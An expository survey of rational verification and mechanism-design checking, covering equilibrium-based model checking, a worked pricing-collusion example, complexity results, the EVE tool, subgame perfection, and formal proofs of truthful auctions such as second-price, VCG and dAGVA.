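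Requiring a property to hold under every possible behaviour can also be too demanding. In *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games*, Brice (2025) considers a self-driving car that must not kill anyone and should reach its destination if possible. If the car had to stay safe even when all other drivers conspired to kill its passenger, its best strategy would be to stay in the garage.

Rational verification considers only behaviour that makes sense given each agent's preferences. The user supplies these preferences along with a model and a temporal property, and the checker examines only the runs that arise when the agents' strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

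### Some equilibria or all of them

Three questions make up most of the subject:

- Non-emptiness: does the system have an equilibrium at all?
- E-Nash: does the property hold in at least one equilibrium?
- A-Nash: does the property hold in every equilibrium?

A property holds in every equilibrium exactly when its negation holds in none, so a program that answers E-Nash can also answer A-Nash. A yes to A-Nash is good news for a designer who wants "eventually a deal". If a regulator fears "prices stay High", a no to E-Nash is reassuring, while a yes means only that prices could stay High when sellers act rationally.

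The answer to A-Nash can also be yes vacuously, because the game has no equilibrium. Most work on rational verification assumes deterministic strategies. Suppose two deterministic programs play rock-paper-scissors forever, scoring 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Either program could win every round by switching to a strategy that anticipates the other's moves, and they can't both be winning every round already. The game therefore has no equilibrium, and A-Nash is true of any property, including both "player 1 wins every round" and "player 2 wins every round". It is therefore sensible to check non-emptiness first, to establish that an equilibrium exists.

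### Punishing whoever deviates

Agents have infinitely many strategies that depend on the history, so a checker can't try them one by one. The standard algorithm instead searches for a run that an equilibrium could produce. In such a run, no agent gains by deviating if the others then punish it as severely as they can.

Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2022), in *On the Complexity of Rational Verification*, give the algorithm in two versions. In the first, each agent has a goal that it either achieves or doesn't:

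1. Guess which agents achieve their goals.
2. For each remaining agent, find the states from which all the others, acting together, can stop it from ever achieving its goal.
3. Delete every joint move at which one of these agents could change its own action and reach a state where the others can no longer stop it.
4. Search what is left for a run that has the property and achieves the goals of the agents chosen in step 1.

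If the search succeeds for some guess, the answer to E-Nash is yes. ATL can express the kind of question asked in step 2, where the group is everyone except the possible deviator.

To see why the algorithm is correct, suppose it finds a run. If every agent follows that run, those that achieve their goals have nothing to gain by deviating. If any other agent deviates, the rest switch permanently to strategies that prevent it from achieving its goal. The run therefore comes from an equilibrium. Conversely, if a run uses one of the deleted moves, some unsuccessful agent can deviate at that point and achieve its goal, so the run doesn't come from an equilibrium.

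This argument works only for goals that don't depend on any finite opening stretch of the run, such as "download a file infinitely often". With a goal like "win at least one auction", an agent might succeed before the punishment takes effect.

In the second version, each agent wants a high long-run average payoff, which is the limit of its average over the first n rounds as n grows, or the lower limit if the average never settles down. An agent's punishment value in a state is the highest long-run average it can still get from there when all the other agents try to keep it low. Gutierrez and colleagues prove that a run ending in a repeating cycle is an equilibrium outcome exactly when no agent could deviate at any point and reach a state where its punishment value is higher than its average on the run.

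### High and Low prices for ever

In the pricing game, both sellers earn 2 if both charge High and 1 if both charge Low. If only one charges Low, it earns 3 and the other earns 0. Suppose they repeat the game forever and each wants a high average payoff.

The ATL formulas for this game showed that each seller can secure 1 per round and that its rival can prevent it from getting more. Each seller's punishment value is therefore 1 in every state, and a run is an equilibrium outcome exactly when both sellers average at least 1 per round.

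Let h be the share of rounds in which both charge High, l the share in which both charge Low, and u₁ and u₂ the shares in which only seller 1 or only seller 2 charges Low. The condition becomes

2h + 3u₁ + l ≥ 1 and 2h + 3u₂ + l ≥ 1.

| What the sellers do for ever | Seller 1's average | Seller 2's average | Equilibrium outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge High | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Both charge Low | 1 | 1 | Yes |
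| They take turns to undercut each other | 1.5 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Both charge High, but seller 2 undercuts in every second round | 1 | 2.5 | Yes |
| Seller 1 charges High, seller 2 charges Low | 0 | 3 | No |

The answer to E-Nash is yes and the answer to A-Nash is no for each of the properties "nobody ever charges Low" and "both always charge Low". A regulator can learn from the check that lasting High prices are compatible with rational behaviour, but not whether these sellers will charge them. The check can also rule out some outcomes. For instance, in no equilibrium does seller 1 always charge High while seller 2 always charges Low from some point on, because seller 1 would do better to charge Low too.

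To sustain High prices, each seller charges High at the start and whenever both have just charged High, and charges Low otherwise. These strategies are memoryless in the five-state model, because once one seller has charged Low, the other never charges High again, so the game can't return to the state in which both have just charged High. Suppose seller 1 undercuts in round 100. It earns 2 in each of the first 99 rounds, 3 in round 100, and at most 1 per round after that. Its average is at most about 1.10 after 1,000 rounds and 1.01 after 10,000, and it tends to 1 at best, compared with 2 if it had kept charging High.

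The extra profit in round 100 has no effect on the long-run average. Sellers who discount future profits would give it some weight, and the threat of punishment may not deter them.

### Fixing one agent's program

Both E-Nash and A-Nash let every agent choose its strategy. The owner of a pricing program may prefer to fix that program and consider only how others would respond. Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard (2023), in *Rational Verification and Checking for Nash and Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Graph Games*, define rational verification as deciding whether one player, called Leader, receives a payoff above a threshold whenever the other players respond rationally. Leader follows either a given finite-state program or any strategy that a protocol permits. Their method builds Leader's program into the game graph, which leaves an ordinary game among the other players.

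With two sellers, only one real decision-maker then remains, and the responses are easy to work out:

| Seller 1's program | Seller 2's best response | Seller 1's average | Seller 2's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always High | Low | 0 | 3 |
| Always Low | Low | 1 | 1 |
| High until somebody charges Low, then always Low | High | 2 | 2 |
| High at first, then copy seller 2's last price | High | 2 | 2 |

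(Because only averages count, seller 2 can make rare exceptions in every case except the third.)

This version of the check gives a more definite result about pricing than A-Nash does for the whole game. A rational rival that knows the program keeps its own price High in all or nearly all rounds against either of the last two programs, but not against "always Low". The result still depends on the rival, since one that charged Low out of habit would bring prices down against every program except the first.

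If every agent's program is known, one can also check directly whether the programs form an equilibrium. Brice and colleagues do this by running two copies of the game side by side. In one, all players follow the given strategies, and in the other, one player may deviate. The strategies are not an equilibrium if the deviator can get a higher payoff in the second copy than in the first. When payoffs are long-run averages, standard graph algorithms can check this in polynomial time by searching the combined graph for a cycle on which the deviator earns more by deviating.

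### What the check costs

The best-studied specification language for this purpose is linear temporal logic (LTL), whose formulas describe a single run using "next", "until" and operators defined from them. If both the goals and the property are LTL formulas, E-Nash is 2EXPTIME-complete. The worst-case running time grows like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, where n is the input size. This is about 4 billion for n = 5 and a 309-digit number for n = 10. One reason is that E-Nash includes the older problem of deciding whether a player can force an LTL goal against all opposition, which is itself 2EXPTIME-complete.

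Gutierrez and colleagues reduce the cost by restricting the formulas. GR(1), short for "general reactivity of rank 1", is the part of LTL with formulas of the form "if each of these things happens infinitely often, then each of those things happens infinitely often". A typical example is "if the buyer keeps making offers, the seller keeps replying". Their results, for models that list every state, are:

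| Agents' goals | Property to check | Complexity of E-Nash |
|---|---|---|
| LTL | LTL | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| GR(1) | LTL | PSPACE-complete |
| GR(1) | GR(1) | Polynomial time for any fixed number of agents |
| Average payoff | LTL | PSPACE-complete |
| Average payoff | GR(1) | NP-complete |

In the third row, the algorithm tries every set of successful agents, so its running time still grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten agents have 1,024 such sets and thirty have about a billion. In the last row, the final search becomes a linear program with a variable for how often the run uses each transition, much like the shares h, l, u₁ and u₂ above.

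GR(1) can't express a deadline or an order of events, such as "no payment until acceptance". It can express indirectly that prices eventually stay High, by stating that "if somebody charges Low infinitely often, then something impossible happens infinitely often". This is true only if the Low prices eventually stop.

These figures apply when every agent sees the whole state. With private information and more than two players, whether an equilibrium exists is undecidable for goals in temporal logic. This is a serious limitation for auctions, where private valuations are usually central. Discounted payoffs are a separate difficulty, since Brice and colleagues show that they make rational verification at least as hard as a number problem that nobody knows how to decide.

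### The EVE tool

*Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (Gutierrez, Najib et al., 2020) describes the Equilibrium Verification Environment (EVE), a tool that performs rational verification for LTL goals. The user writes each agent as a module, with the variables it controls and rules for how it may update them in different circumstances, and gives each agent a goal. EVE can then determine whether an equilibrium exists, check whether a formula holds in some or all equilibria, and construct strategies for the agents.

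Goals in EVE are yes-or-no, so the payoffs in the pricing game have to be restated as goals of that kind. For example, each seller could be given the goal "infinitely often, earn at least 2 in a round". Permanent High pricing achieves both sellers' goals, so it is an equilibrium. Permanent Low pricing achieves neither, but it is still an equilibrium because a seller can't earn 2 against a rival that always charges Low. Both are also equilibria under average payoffs.

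EVE converts the problem into a collection of parity games. In a parity game, two opponents move a token around a graph whose states carry numbers, and the winner depends on whether the smallest number that comes up infinitely often is even or odd. Good algorithms exist for these games, while earlier methods for finding equilibria relied on more complicated techniques. The graphs can still be doubly exponential in the size of the input, which is unavoidable in the worst case. In experiments by Gutierrez and colleagues, EVE compared favourably with the other tools for rational verification.

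EVE also defines strategies so that two models that behave identically, step for step, have the same equilibria even if their state graphs differ. This is useful for certificates because, under some other definitions, such models can have different equilibria, and the verdict would depend on how the modeller drew the graph. Gutierrez and colleagues wrote in 2020 that EVE was the only tool of its kind with this guarantee.

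### Which equilibrium, and how would the agents find it?

One objection to rational verification is that a game may have many equilibria, and the theory doesn't predict which one the agents will play. In an example from Wooldridge and colleagues, two agents share files. In each round an agent either uploads or downloads, and a download succeeds only if the other agent is uploading. Both want to download successfully again and again. Both succeed in some equilibria, but neither does in others, such as when both always try to download, since neither can then do better by changing only its own strategy.

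Agents can also fail when their strategies are not in equilibrium. In a third pair of strategies, both agents upload in the first round and then alternate between downloading and uploading. They always upload at the same time, so neither receives anything. Either agent could fix this by shifting its schedule by one round. Wooldridge and colleagues used EAGLE, an earlier prototype that tests given strategies, to confirm that this pair is not an equilibrium and that the pair in which both agents only download is.

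A-Nash doesn't require predicting which equilibrium the agents will reach, because it covers all of them, but it often fails for that same reason, as it does for pricing. An alternative is to change the game. Wooldridge and colleagues point to research on taxes that remove bad equilibria or make good ones more attractive, and on announcements that change what the agents believe.

The pricing game shows that such a tax needs checking too. Suppose a regulator fines each seller 1.5 for each round in which both charge High, reducing each seller's payoff in that round from 2 to 0.5. The punishment value is still 1, so permanent High pricing is no longer an equilibrium outcome. However, the sellers could both charge High in half of the rounds and take turns undercutting each other in the rest. Each would then average 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1, which equals the punishment value, so the fine still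 allows both to charge High half of the time.

A related objection is that agents would have to know each other's strategies, because an equilibrium strategy is a best reply to what the others actually do. Game theorists sometimes reply that rationality is common knowledge, meaning that everyone is rational, everyone knows this, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. An agent could then work out what the others will do.

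This reply works well in a single round of the pricing game, because Low is better whatever the rival does. It is much weaker when there are several equilibria. Two drivers who meet on a narrow lane may each be certain the other is rational but still not know whether to keep left or right. They need a convention, past experience or a way to communicate. Two sellers who could settle on permanent High, permanent Low or something in between face the same problem. Fixing one agent's program, as Brice and colleagues do, removes part of the difficulty, provided the other agents can inspect that program or learn how it behaves.

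Nash equilibrium also considers only agents that deviate alone; concepts such as the core and strong secure equilibrium deal with groups.

### Threats that nobody would carry out

The punishment algorithm assumes that agents will punish a deviator even if this hurts them. Brice and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game that we can read as a negotiation. The first player can stay out, which gives both players 0, or start talks. The second player can then settle, which gives both 1, or break off, which gives both 0. Staying out is an equilibrium outcome if the second player's strategy is to break off. But if talks began, the second player would get 0 instead of 1 by carrying out this threat.

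The usual remedy is subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, including histories that would never occur if the players followed those strategies. In the negotiation, this leaves only the outcome in which the players settle.

Requiring subgame perfection has a less welcome effect on the pricing game, where it rules out one way of sustaining High prices but leaves a harsher one. Suppose both sellers start with High and then copy each other's last price. This is a Nash equilibrium for average payoffs, but it isn't subgame-perfect. If seller 1 undercuts once, the two programs take turns undercutting for ever and average 1.5 each. Seller 2 would do better to ignore the first undercut, since both would then return to High and average 2. By contrast, "High until somebody charges Low, then always Low" is subgame-perfect if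 both sellers use it. Once both are charging Low for ever, neither can gain by changing alone, so the threat is credible.

For average payoffs, Brice and colleagues' problem is coNP-complete both before and after the change to subgame-perfect equilibrium. If each player wants to reach a target as quickly as possible, as a bargainer in a hurry might, the change raises the complexity from coNP-complete to PSPACE-complete.

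Subgame-perfect equilibrium is stricter than Nash equilibrium but can be easier to check. Rajasekaran and Vardi (2026), in *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems*, study games with chance events, randomised strategies and a fixed number of rounds. Each agent wants to maximise its probability of reaching certain states. They show that checking whether given programs, one for each agent, form a subgame-perfect equilibrium is in PSPACE, while checking whether they form a Nash equilibrium is EXPTIME-complete. They call the result "highly counterintuitive", since every subgame-perfect equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium.

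Checking for subgame-perfect equilibrium splits into parts that can run in parallel, whereas checking for Nash equilibrium has steps that must happen in sequence. Roughly, in a game with a last round, strategies are subgame-perfect if no agent can gain by changing one action in one situation and then returning to its strategy, so a checker can test each situation separately. That test is too strict for Nash equilibrium, which allows foolish plans for situations that never arise. The checker must instead work out the best complete plan for an agent that deviates, starting from the last round and moving backwards. The number of rounds can be huge because the input gives it in binary, where 20 digits are enough for a million rounds.

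The result of the collusion check also depends on whether the model has a last round that the sellers know in advance. Suppose the sellers play exactly 1,000 rounds and each seller's payoff is its total profit. In round 1,000, Low earns more whatever the rival does, so both choose it regardless of what happened before. Nothing in round 999 can then affect round 1,000, so both choose Low in round 999 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Permanent Low pricing is now the only subgame-perfect outcome, so the check no longer finds that collusion is possible.

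### When no response is rational

In the games that Rajasekaran and Vardi study, a subgame-perfect equilibrium always exists, because one can construct it backwards from the last round. In endless games with average payoffs, one may not exist. Brice and colleagues illustrate this with two active players, Alice and Bob, who take turns deciding whether to stop. If Alice stops, both get 1. If Bob stops, both get 2. If nobody ever stops, Alice gets 0 and Bob gets 3.

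Suppose that this game had a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The contradiction takes three steps:

1. Alice never stops. If she planned to stop at some turn, consider what would happen if she waited instead. Play couldn't go on for ever, since she would then get 0 and prefer to stop. Nor could Alice be the next to stop, since Bob would stop just before her to get 2 instead of 1. So Bob would be the one to stop, and Alice would get 2 by waiting, which is better than 1.
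2. Since Alice never stops, Bob never stops either, because he prefers 3 to 2.
3. Since Bob never stops, Alice gets 0, and she would do better to stop.

Now suppose we add Leader, who has no moves and always gets 0. By the definition, Leader's strategy guarantees a payoff above 1 against every rational response, because there are no rational responses to check. Brice and colleagues call this the "temptation of chaos". A designer could pass the check by building a system in which the other agents have no stable way to behave. Repeated rock-paper-scissors has the same problem under Nash equilibrium, but there the cause is the ban on random strategies. In the turn-based games that Brice and colleagues study, the problem arises only for subgame-perfect equilibrium with average payoffs.

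Their repaired definition, achaotic rational verification, replaces "rational" with "as rational as possible". In an ε-subgame-perfect equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by deviating after any history. The checker finds the smallest ε for which such an equilibrium exists and requires the property to hold in every equilibrium for that ε. Brice proves that average-payoff games always have a smallest ε and that it can be written with a reasonable number of digits. If an ordinary subgame-perfect equilibrium exists, the smallest ε is 0 and the definition is the same as before.

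For Alice and Bob, the smallest ε is 1. In one such approximate equilibrium, each player stops at the first opportunity, although Alice could gain 1 by waiting for Bob. Leader still gets 0, so the claim that Leader gets more than 1 now correctly fails. The repair makes the problem somewhat harder, P^NP-complete instead of coNP-complete, because the checker must first find the smallest ε by binary search. The value of ε is worth reporting along with the verdict. Here Alice could double her payoff by deviating, so there is little reason to expect her to follow the approximate equilibrium.

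## Truthful bidding as a property of auction rules

Rational agents are hard to predict when a game has many equilibria. An auction avoids this problem if its rules make truthful bidding a dominant strategy, because a bidding agent then doesn't need to predict what others will bid. Its owner can tell it to bid what the item is worth to the owner.

To define this exactly, suppose that each bidder reports a valuation. Write u(r, b | v) for a bidder's payoff when its true valuation is v, it reports r and the others report b. The rules are strategy-proof if

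u(v, b | v) ≥ u(r, b | v)

for every bidder and every v, r and b. The reports in b may be lies, mistakes or the output of a faulty program, and truth must still be a best choice.

Bayesian incentive compatibility is a weaker property. It requires truthful bidding to be best only on average over the other bidders' valuations, assuming that those bidders report truthfully and that everyone knows the probability distribution their valuations follow.

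A first-price auction can be modified so that truthful bidding is best on average but not against every rival bid. With two bidders and valuations equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, each bidder in a standard first-price auction bids half its valuation in equilibrium. Suppose instead that the highest bidder wins but pays only half of what it reported. Against a truthful rival, a report of r wins with probability r, so a bidder with valuation v has an average payoff of r(v − r/2), which is largest at r = v. But a bidder with a valuation of 0.8 who learns that its rival will report 0.1 should report slightly more than 0.1, and pay about 0.05 instead of 0.40.

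The guarantee also fails when beliefs are wrong. If the rival's valuation in fact never exceeds 0.5, the same bidder gains 0.40 by reporting truthfully and 0.55 by reporting 0.5.

A strategy-proof rule is Bayesian incentive compatible under any beliefs, since an inequality that holds for every b also holds on average. Conversely, a rule that is Bayesian incentive compatible under every belief is strategy-proof, because for each b, a bidder could be certain that the others' valuations are b.

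The halving trick is an instance of the revelation principle, by which one can adapt any auction with an equilibrium so that truthful reporting is an equilibrium with the same outcome. *Scalable Neural Incentive Design with Parameterized Mean-Field Approximation* (2025) uses "strategyproof" for auctions in which bidders are truthful in equilibrium. Because usage varies, a certificate should include the inequality as well as the term.

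Both properties describe the rules, and neither guarantees that participants will report their preferences truthfully. *Computer-aided Verification in Mechanism Design* (Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues, 2016) cites interviews with parents in Denver and New Orleans, where officials had advised families to list schools in their true order of preference. Few parents trusted the advice, and many acted on mistaken beliefs about how the system worked. In a strategy-proof system that matches psychology students in Israel to graduate programmes, nearly 20% of applicants obviously misrepresented their preferences.

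### Checking the small auction

In the small auction, where ties go to bidder 1, bidder 1's payoffs under the second-price rule are as follows, with truthful bids in bold:

| Valuation | Bid | Rival bids 1 | Rival bids 2 | Rival bids 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **1** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | **2** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
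| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | **3** | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The full model has 81 cases, but bidder 1's payoff doesn't depend on its rival's valuation, so these 27 are enough. Each of the nine truthful payoffs must be at least as high as the payoffs from the two alternative bids, which makes 18 comparisons for bidder 1 and another 18 for bidder 2. The truthful payoff is higher in 10 of the 36 comparisons and equal in the other 26, so the second-price rule is strategy-proof in this auction.

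Under the first-price rule, truthful bidding earns less than the alternative in 5 of the 36 comparisons. For example, if bidder 1 has a valuation of 3 and bidder 2 bids 1, bidder 1 gains nothing by bidding 3 but gains 2 by bidding 1. One such case is enough to refute strategy-proofness, and a model checker could return it as a counterexample. An auctioneer may still prefer the first-price rule. *Scalable Neural Incentive Design with Parameterized Mean-Field Approximation* reports that Google moved to first-price auctions for advertisements in 2019, citing their greater transparency.

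With n bidders and k possible values for both valuations and bids, the number of comparisons is n(k − 1)kⁿ:

| Bidders | 3 levels | 10 levels | 100 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36 | 1,800 | 1.98 million |
| 5 | 2,430 | 4.5 million | 4.95 trillion |
| 10 | 1.18 million | 900 billion | 9.9 × 10²² |

Most of these comparisons are redundant because, apart from ties, the highest rival bid is the only rival bid that affects a bidder's payoff in a second-price auction. A person can see this easily, but a program that simply lists cases doesn't use it.

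### Model checking with any number of bidders

*Abstractions for Model-Checking Game-theoretic Properties of Auctions* (Tadjouddine, Guerin and Vasconcelos, 2008) is motivated by roaming software agents. An agent arrives at an unfamiliar auction, downloads the rules and must work out, with limited computing power, whether it can safely bid its valuation.

They first gave the model checker SPIN an ordinary model of the second-price auction, with bids from 0 to 1000. SPIN took 1.20 seconds for 100 bidders, 6.44 for 300 and 8.29 for 600. With 700 bidders, it ran out of memory on a machine with 2 GB.

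These runs probably did not cover the full state space, although the researchers say they did. With 600 bidders there are more than 10¹⁸⁰⁰ combinations of whole-number bids, far too many to visit one by one in eight seconds. The researchers also used SPIN's bitstate mode, which saves memory by storing only a hash of each state. Two states can have the same hash, and SPIN may then skip one of them. The runs are best regarded as a broad search for counterexamples.

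Their second attempt simplified the model with program slicing and abstraction. Slicing removed the lines of code that don't affect the payoff in question, such as those that compute the rival's payoff. Abstraction reduced every number to one of three cases: below, equal to or above the valuation. The opponents' bids matter only for which of these cases they include, which gives seven non-empty combinations. With three possible bids for the bidder, there are 3 × 7 = 21 cases to check. SPIN took 0.31 seconds with abstraction alone and 0.25 seconds with both.

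Arithmetic on the abstract values is imprecise. One low number minus another may be negative or low, so SPIN has to check both outcomes. The method is therefore sound but not complete. If the abstract auction passes, so does the real one, but a failure may be an artefact of the abstraction.

It is easy to make small mistakes in the manual part of the method. In the researchers' subtraction table, the valuation minus a lower bid is always less than the valuation, which is wrong for a bid of 0 because the difference then equals the valuation. The conclusion still holds because the second-price auction is strategy-proof, but SPIN could not detect the error.

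Tadjouddine and colleagues suggest that the designer find the abstraction once and publish it with the auction, so that visiting agents only need to run the final check.

### Writing the properties as formulas

SPIN checked an assertion written for one auction. Maubert and colleagues instead express the standard requirements in SLK[F], the version of Strategy Logic with numerical values and private information, so that the same formulas apply to many auctions. For strategy-proofness, let "truth" be the strategy of reporting one's valuation. For each bidder a, the formula is

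∀t ∀t′ [ (a, t)(others, t′) eventually (over and uₐ) ≤ (a, truth)(others, t′) eventually (over and uₐ) ].

Here t is any alternative strategy for bidder a, t′ is any combination of strategies for the other bidders, and "eventually (over and uₐ)" gives a's final payoff. The formula for Nash equilibrium is nearly the same, but it fixes the others' strategies at equilibrium instead of letting t′ vary. Maubert and colleagues prove that a one-round auction in which bidders report valuations is strategy-proof exactly when the formula has value 1 for every bidder and every combination of valuations.

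They also define several properties of the final outcome:

- individual rationality: every agent's payoff is at least 0, so nobody would have done better by staying out;
- efficiency: the allocation has the highest total value to the agents of all possible allocations;
- strong budget balance: the payments sum to exactly 0, as they must when buyers pay sellers and no money enters or leaves;
- weak budget balance: the payments sum to at least 0, so the organiser doesn't lose money.

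These formulas have the form "there is an equilibrium that leads to the prescribed outcome, and the property holds there". They do not cover other equilibria, which can be bad even in a strategy-proof auction. Suppose that in the small second-price auction bidder 1 always bids 1 and bidder 2 always bids 3. Bidder 2 wins at a price of 1, which is never a loss. Bidder 1 could win only by bidding 3 and paying 3, which is never a gain. These bids are therefore a Nash equilibrium for all nine pairs of valuations. Truthful bidding makes the auction efficient, but this equilibrium is inefficient when the item is worth 3 to bidder 1 and 1 to bidder 2.

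SLK[F] can handle mechanisms with several stages, unlike an earlier logic for checking whether voting rules are strategy-proof. In Maubert and colleagues' example, a descending auction, bidders only bid or wait. They never report a valuation, so the definition of strategy-proofness doesn't apply directly, but the other properties do. The auction is individually rational because a bidder can always wait until the end and get a payoff of 0, so no equilibrium can leave a bidder with less. The auction has weak budget balance because the price never falls below 0.

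### Truth on average

SLK[F] has no probabilities, so it can't express Bayesian incentive compatibility. *Formal Verification of Bayesian Mechanisms* (Mittelmann, Maubert and colleagues, 2022) uses Probabilistic Strategy Logic, which has terms for the probability that something happens when the agents follow given strategies. An agent's expected payoff is the sum of its payoffs in each outcome, weighted by these probabilities.

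The expectation depends on what the agent knows. Ex ante, before any agent learns its valuation, the expectation averages over all valuations. At the interim stage, when an agent knows only its own valuation, the expectation averages over the others' valuations. Ex post, when all valuations are known, only the randomness in the rules and the strategies remains to average over. Bayesian incentive compatibility is an interim property. Its formula holds if, for every agent and every valuation it might have, no other strategy gives a higher interim payoff than bidding truthfully when the others bid truthfully.

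The dAGVA mechanism, named after Claude d'Aspremont, Louis-André Gérard-Varet and Kenneth Arrow, meets this requirement while keeping all payments among the participants. Each agent receives a payment equal to the average value the others would get from the outcome, given its report, and helps fund the same kind of payment to everyone else.

Consider this mechanism in the small auction, with all three valuations equally likely. Bidder 1 receives 5/3 if it bids 1, 1 if it bids 2 and nothing if it bids 3. It pays bidder 2 an amount that depends on bidder 2's bid: 2 for a bid of 1, 5/3 for a bid of 2 and 1 for a bid of 3, or 14/9 on average. If bidder 1's valuation is 3, its average payoffs are:

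| Bid | Average value from winning | Received | Paid on average | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5/3 | 14/9 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 14/9 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 14/9 | 1.44 |

On average, no bid gives bidder 1 a higher payoff than bidding its true valuation of 3. The same holds for bidder 1's other valuations and for all of bidder 2's. But if bidder 1 knew that bidder 2 would bid 1, it would get only 3 − 2 = 1 by bidding 3, and 3 + 5/3 − 2 ≈ 2.67 by bidding 1. The mechanism is therefore Bayesian incentive compatible but not strategy-proof.

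Mittelmann and colleagues point out that the mechanism is not individually rational either. This does not show in the small auction because nobody owns the item beforehand. If bidder 1 already owned the item and valued it at 3, they would get 3 by staying out but only 1.44 by taking part under the same payments.

They also model an auction with random choices, "Buy-It-Now or Take-a-Chance". Bidders first choose whether to buy at a fixed, fairly high price. If only one does, it gets the item at that price. If several do, they compete in a second-price auction with the fixed price as the minimum. If nobody does, the auctioneer picks a winner at random from the top few bidders, and the winner pays the highest bid below that group or a lower minimum price. Suppose there are two bidders, the fixed price is 0.4, the lower minimum is 0, and the random draw includes both. When its rival takes a chance,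 a bidder with valuation v gets v − 0.4 by buying and an average of v/2 by taking a chance, so it should buy if v is above 0.8. With more bidders, the price after the draw can depend on a rival's bid, and the best threshold then depends on the bidder's beliefs about its rivals. Truthful bidding is dominant in the later stages, but the first choice requires a bidder to predict what its rivals will do.

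Checking these formulas is possible in principle if strategies are memoryless, but undecidable if strategies can depend on the full history. Even in the memoryless case, the computer memory needed can grow exponentially with the size of the model and triply exponentially with the length of the formula. The formulas are long because they add up payoffs over combinations of valuations, and ten bidders with three possible valuations each have 59,049 combinations.

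Mittelmann and colleagues take their example results from the economics literature and do not run a model checker on them. One of these results is wrong as written, and even a small automatic check could have caught the error. It states that in Bayesian equilibrium, the descending auction gives the item to the bidder with the highest valuation at a price equal to that valuation. A bidder who pays its full valuation gains nothing, and would do better to let the price fall one step further, since its rivals may all have much lower valuations. The standard result is that the descending auction is equivalent to a sealed first-price auction, in which the winner pays its bid.

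### Auctions in which bidders recruit bidders

All these models fix the set of bidders in advance. In a diffusion auction, a seller can pay a bidder to invite its friends. A bidder would otherwise not invite them, because each friend would be a competitor. Designers therefore try to write rules under which inviting friends leaves a bidder no worse off.

*Formal Verification of Diffusion Auctions* provides a logic for the sellers' side of auctions. In one example, a seller has a budget of 5 and two bidders, who value the item at 1 and 2. The winner pays its full valuation, so the seller would end up with 7. If the seller instead pays its whole budget to the first bidder to invite a friend who values the item at 9, it ends up with 9. That friend knows somebody who would pay 10, but the seller can't afford a second round of invitations. A formula can describe this by naming the invitations and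 comparing the seller's wealth before and after.

Checking such a formula takes polynomial time, provided the auction's rules are quick to compute. The logic can also express that a given set of simultaneous invitations is a Nash equilibrium among sellers, by listing every other bidder that each seller could have paid. Deciding whether some sequence of invitations reaches a goal the sellers share is NP-complete. A proposed sequence is easy to check, but all known methods for finding one take exponential time in the worst case.

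The logic takes bidders' valuations as given, and modeling their strategies remains future work. It can therefore be used to verify a seller's plan, but not yet to check whether bidders should report their valuations truthfully or forward the invitation.

### Truthfulness as a relation between two runs

Barthe and colleagues start from a program that computes one bidder's payoff and compare two runs of it. The tool they use, HOARe², lets the user attach conditions that mention both runs. Truthfulness needs three:

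- the bidder's true valuation is the same in both runs;
- in the first run, its bid equals its valuation;
- its payoff in the first run is at least as high as in the second.

The bid in the second run can be anything, so a proof that the first two conditions imply the third covers every possible misreport.

The proof for the second-price auction is short. Let m be the highest rival bid, which is the same whether the bidder bids its true value v or another amount. If both bids would win, the payoff is v − m either way, and if both would lose, it is 0 either way. If only the truthful bid would win, then v ≥ m, so its payoff v − m is at least the 0 from the other bid. If only the other bid would win, then v ≤ m, so its payoff v − m is at most the 0 from bidding truthfully. The argument holds for any number of bidders and any valuations.

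Barthe and colleagues used this approach for the first formal proof that the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism is truthful. VCG extends the second-price rule to any set of outcomes. It chooses the outcome with the highest total reported value and charges each agent for the loss its presence causes the others. An agent's payoff then equals its own value plus the others' reported value, minus an amount it can't influence. If the agent reports truthfully, the mechanism maximises the sum of the first two terms, so lying can't increase its payoff.

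Their main example is harder: a general method, due to Jason Hartline, Robert Kleinberg and Azarakhsh Malekian, for turning any algorithm that picks outcomes into a Bayesian incentive compatible mechanism. It never gives the algorithm an agent's actual report:

1. It mixes the report with random draws from the distribution of valuations.
2. It makes an equally long list of fresh draws, called surrogates.
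3. It uses the VCG mechanism to match the items on the two lists, and passes on the surrogate matched with the agent's report.

Reporting truthfully is best for each agent because the matching is truthful and the surrogates follow the same distribution as real valuations. Each agent can therefore treat the others' surrogates as if they were honest reports.

The researchers wrote the program and its conditions, and automatic solvers proved all but three of the resulting claims. The researchers proved two minor ones in the proof assistant Coq. They proved the third, about the surrogates' distribution, in EasyCrypt, a tool for showing that two programs are equivalent by transforming one into the other step by step. The proof covers an idealised version of the method, in which the program can compute exact averages.

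Barthe and colleagues see such proofs as certificates. The designer, who understands the mechanism, does the hard work of constructing the proof once, and each participant's software can then check it automatically. This suits software agents better than the parents in Denver and New Orleans, who would have had to trust the proof checker as well as the school officials.

### Proofs that come with working code

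A theorem about an auction doesn't guarantee that the program running the auction follows the same rules. One remedy is to generate the program from the verified definitions. Kerber and colleagues describe how Caminati and co-workers did this in Isabelle for a combinatorial Vickrey auction, in which bidders can bid on bundles of goods. Caminati's team defined the auction in two ways. The first definition was close to the textbook and stated only the properties the result must have, for instance that the maximum of a list is an element at least as large as all the others. The second was an algorithm that computes the result. They proved the two equivalent, and Isabelle generated executable code from the algorithm.

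Their theorems establish that the auction sells only available goods, never charges a negative price and always produces exactly one result. The theorems don't cover incentives, as Barthe and colleagues point out.

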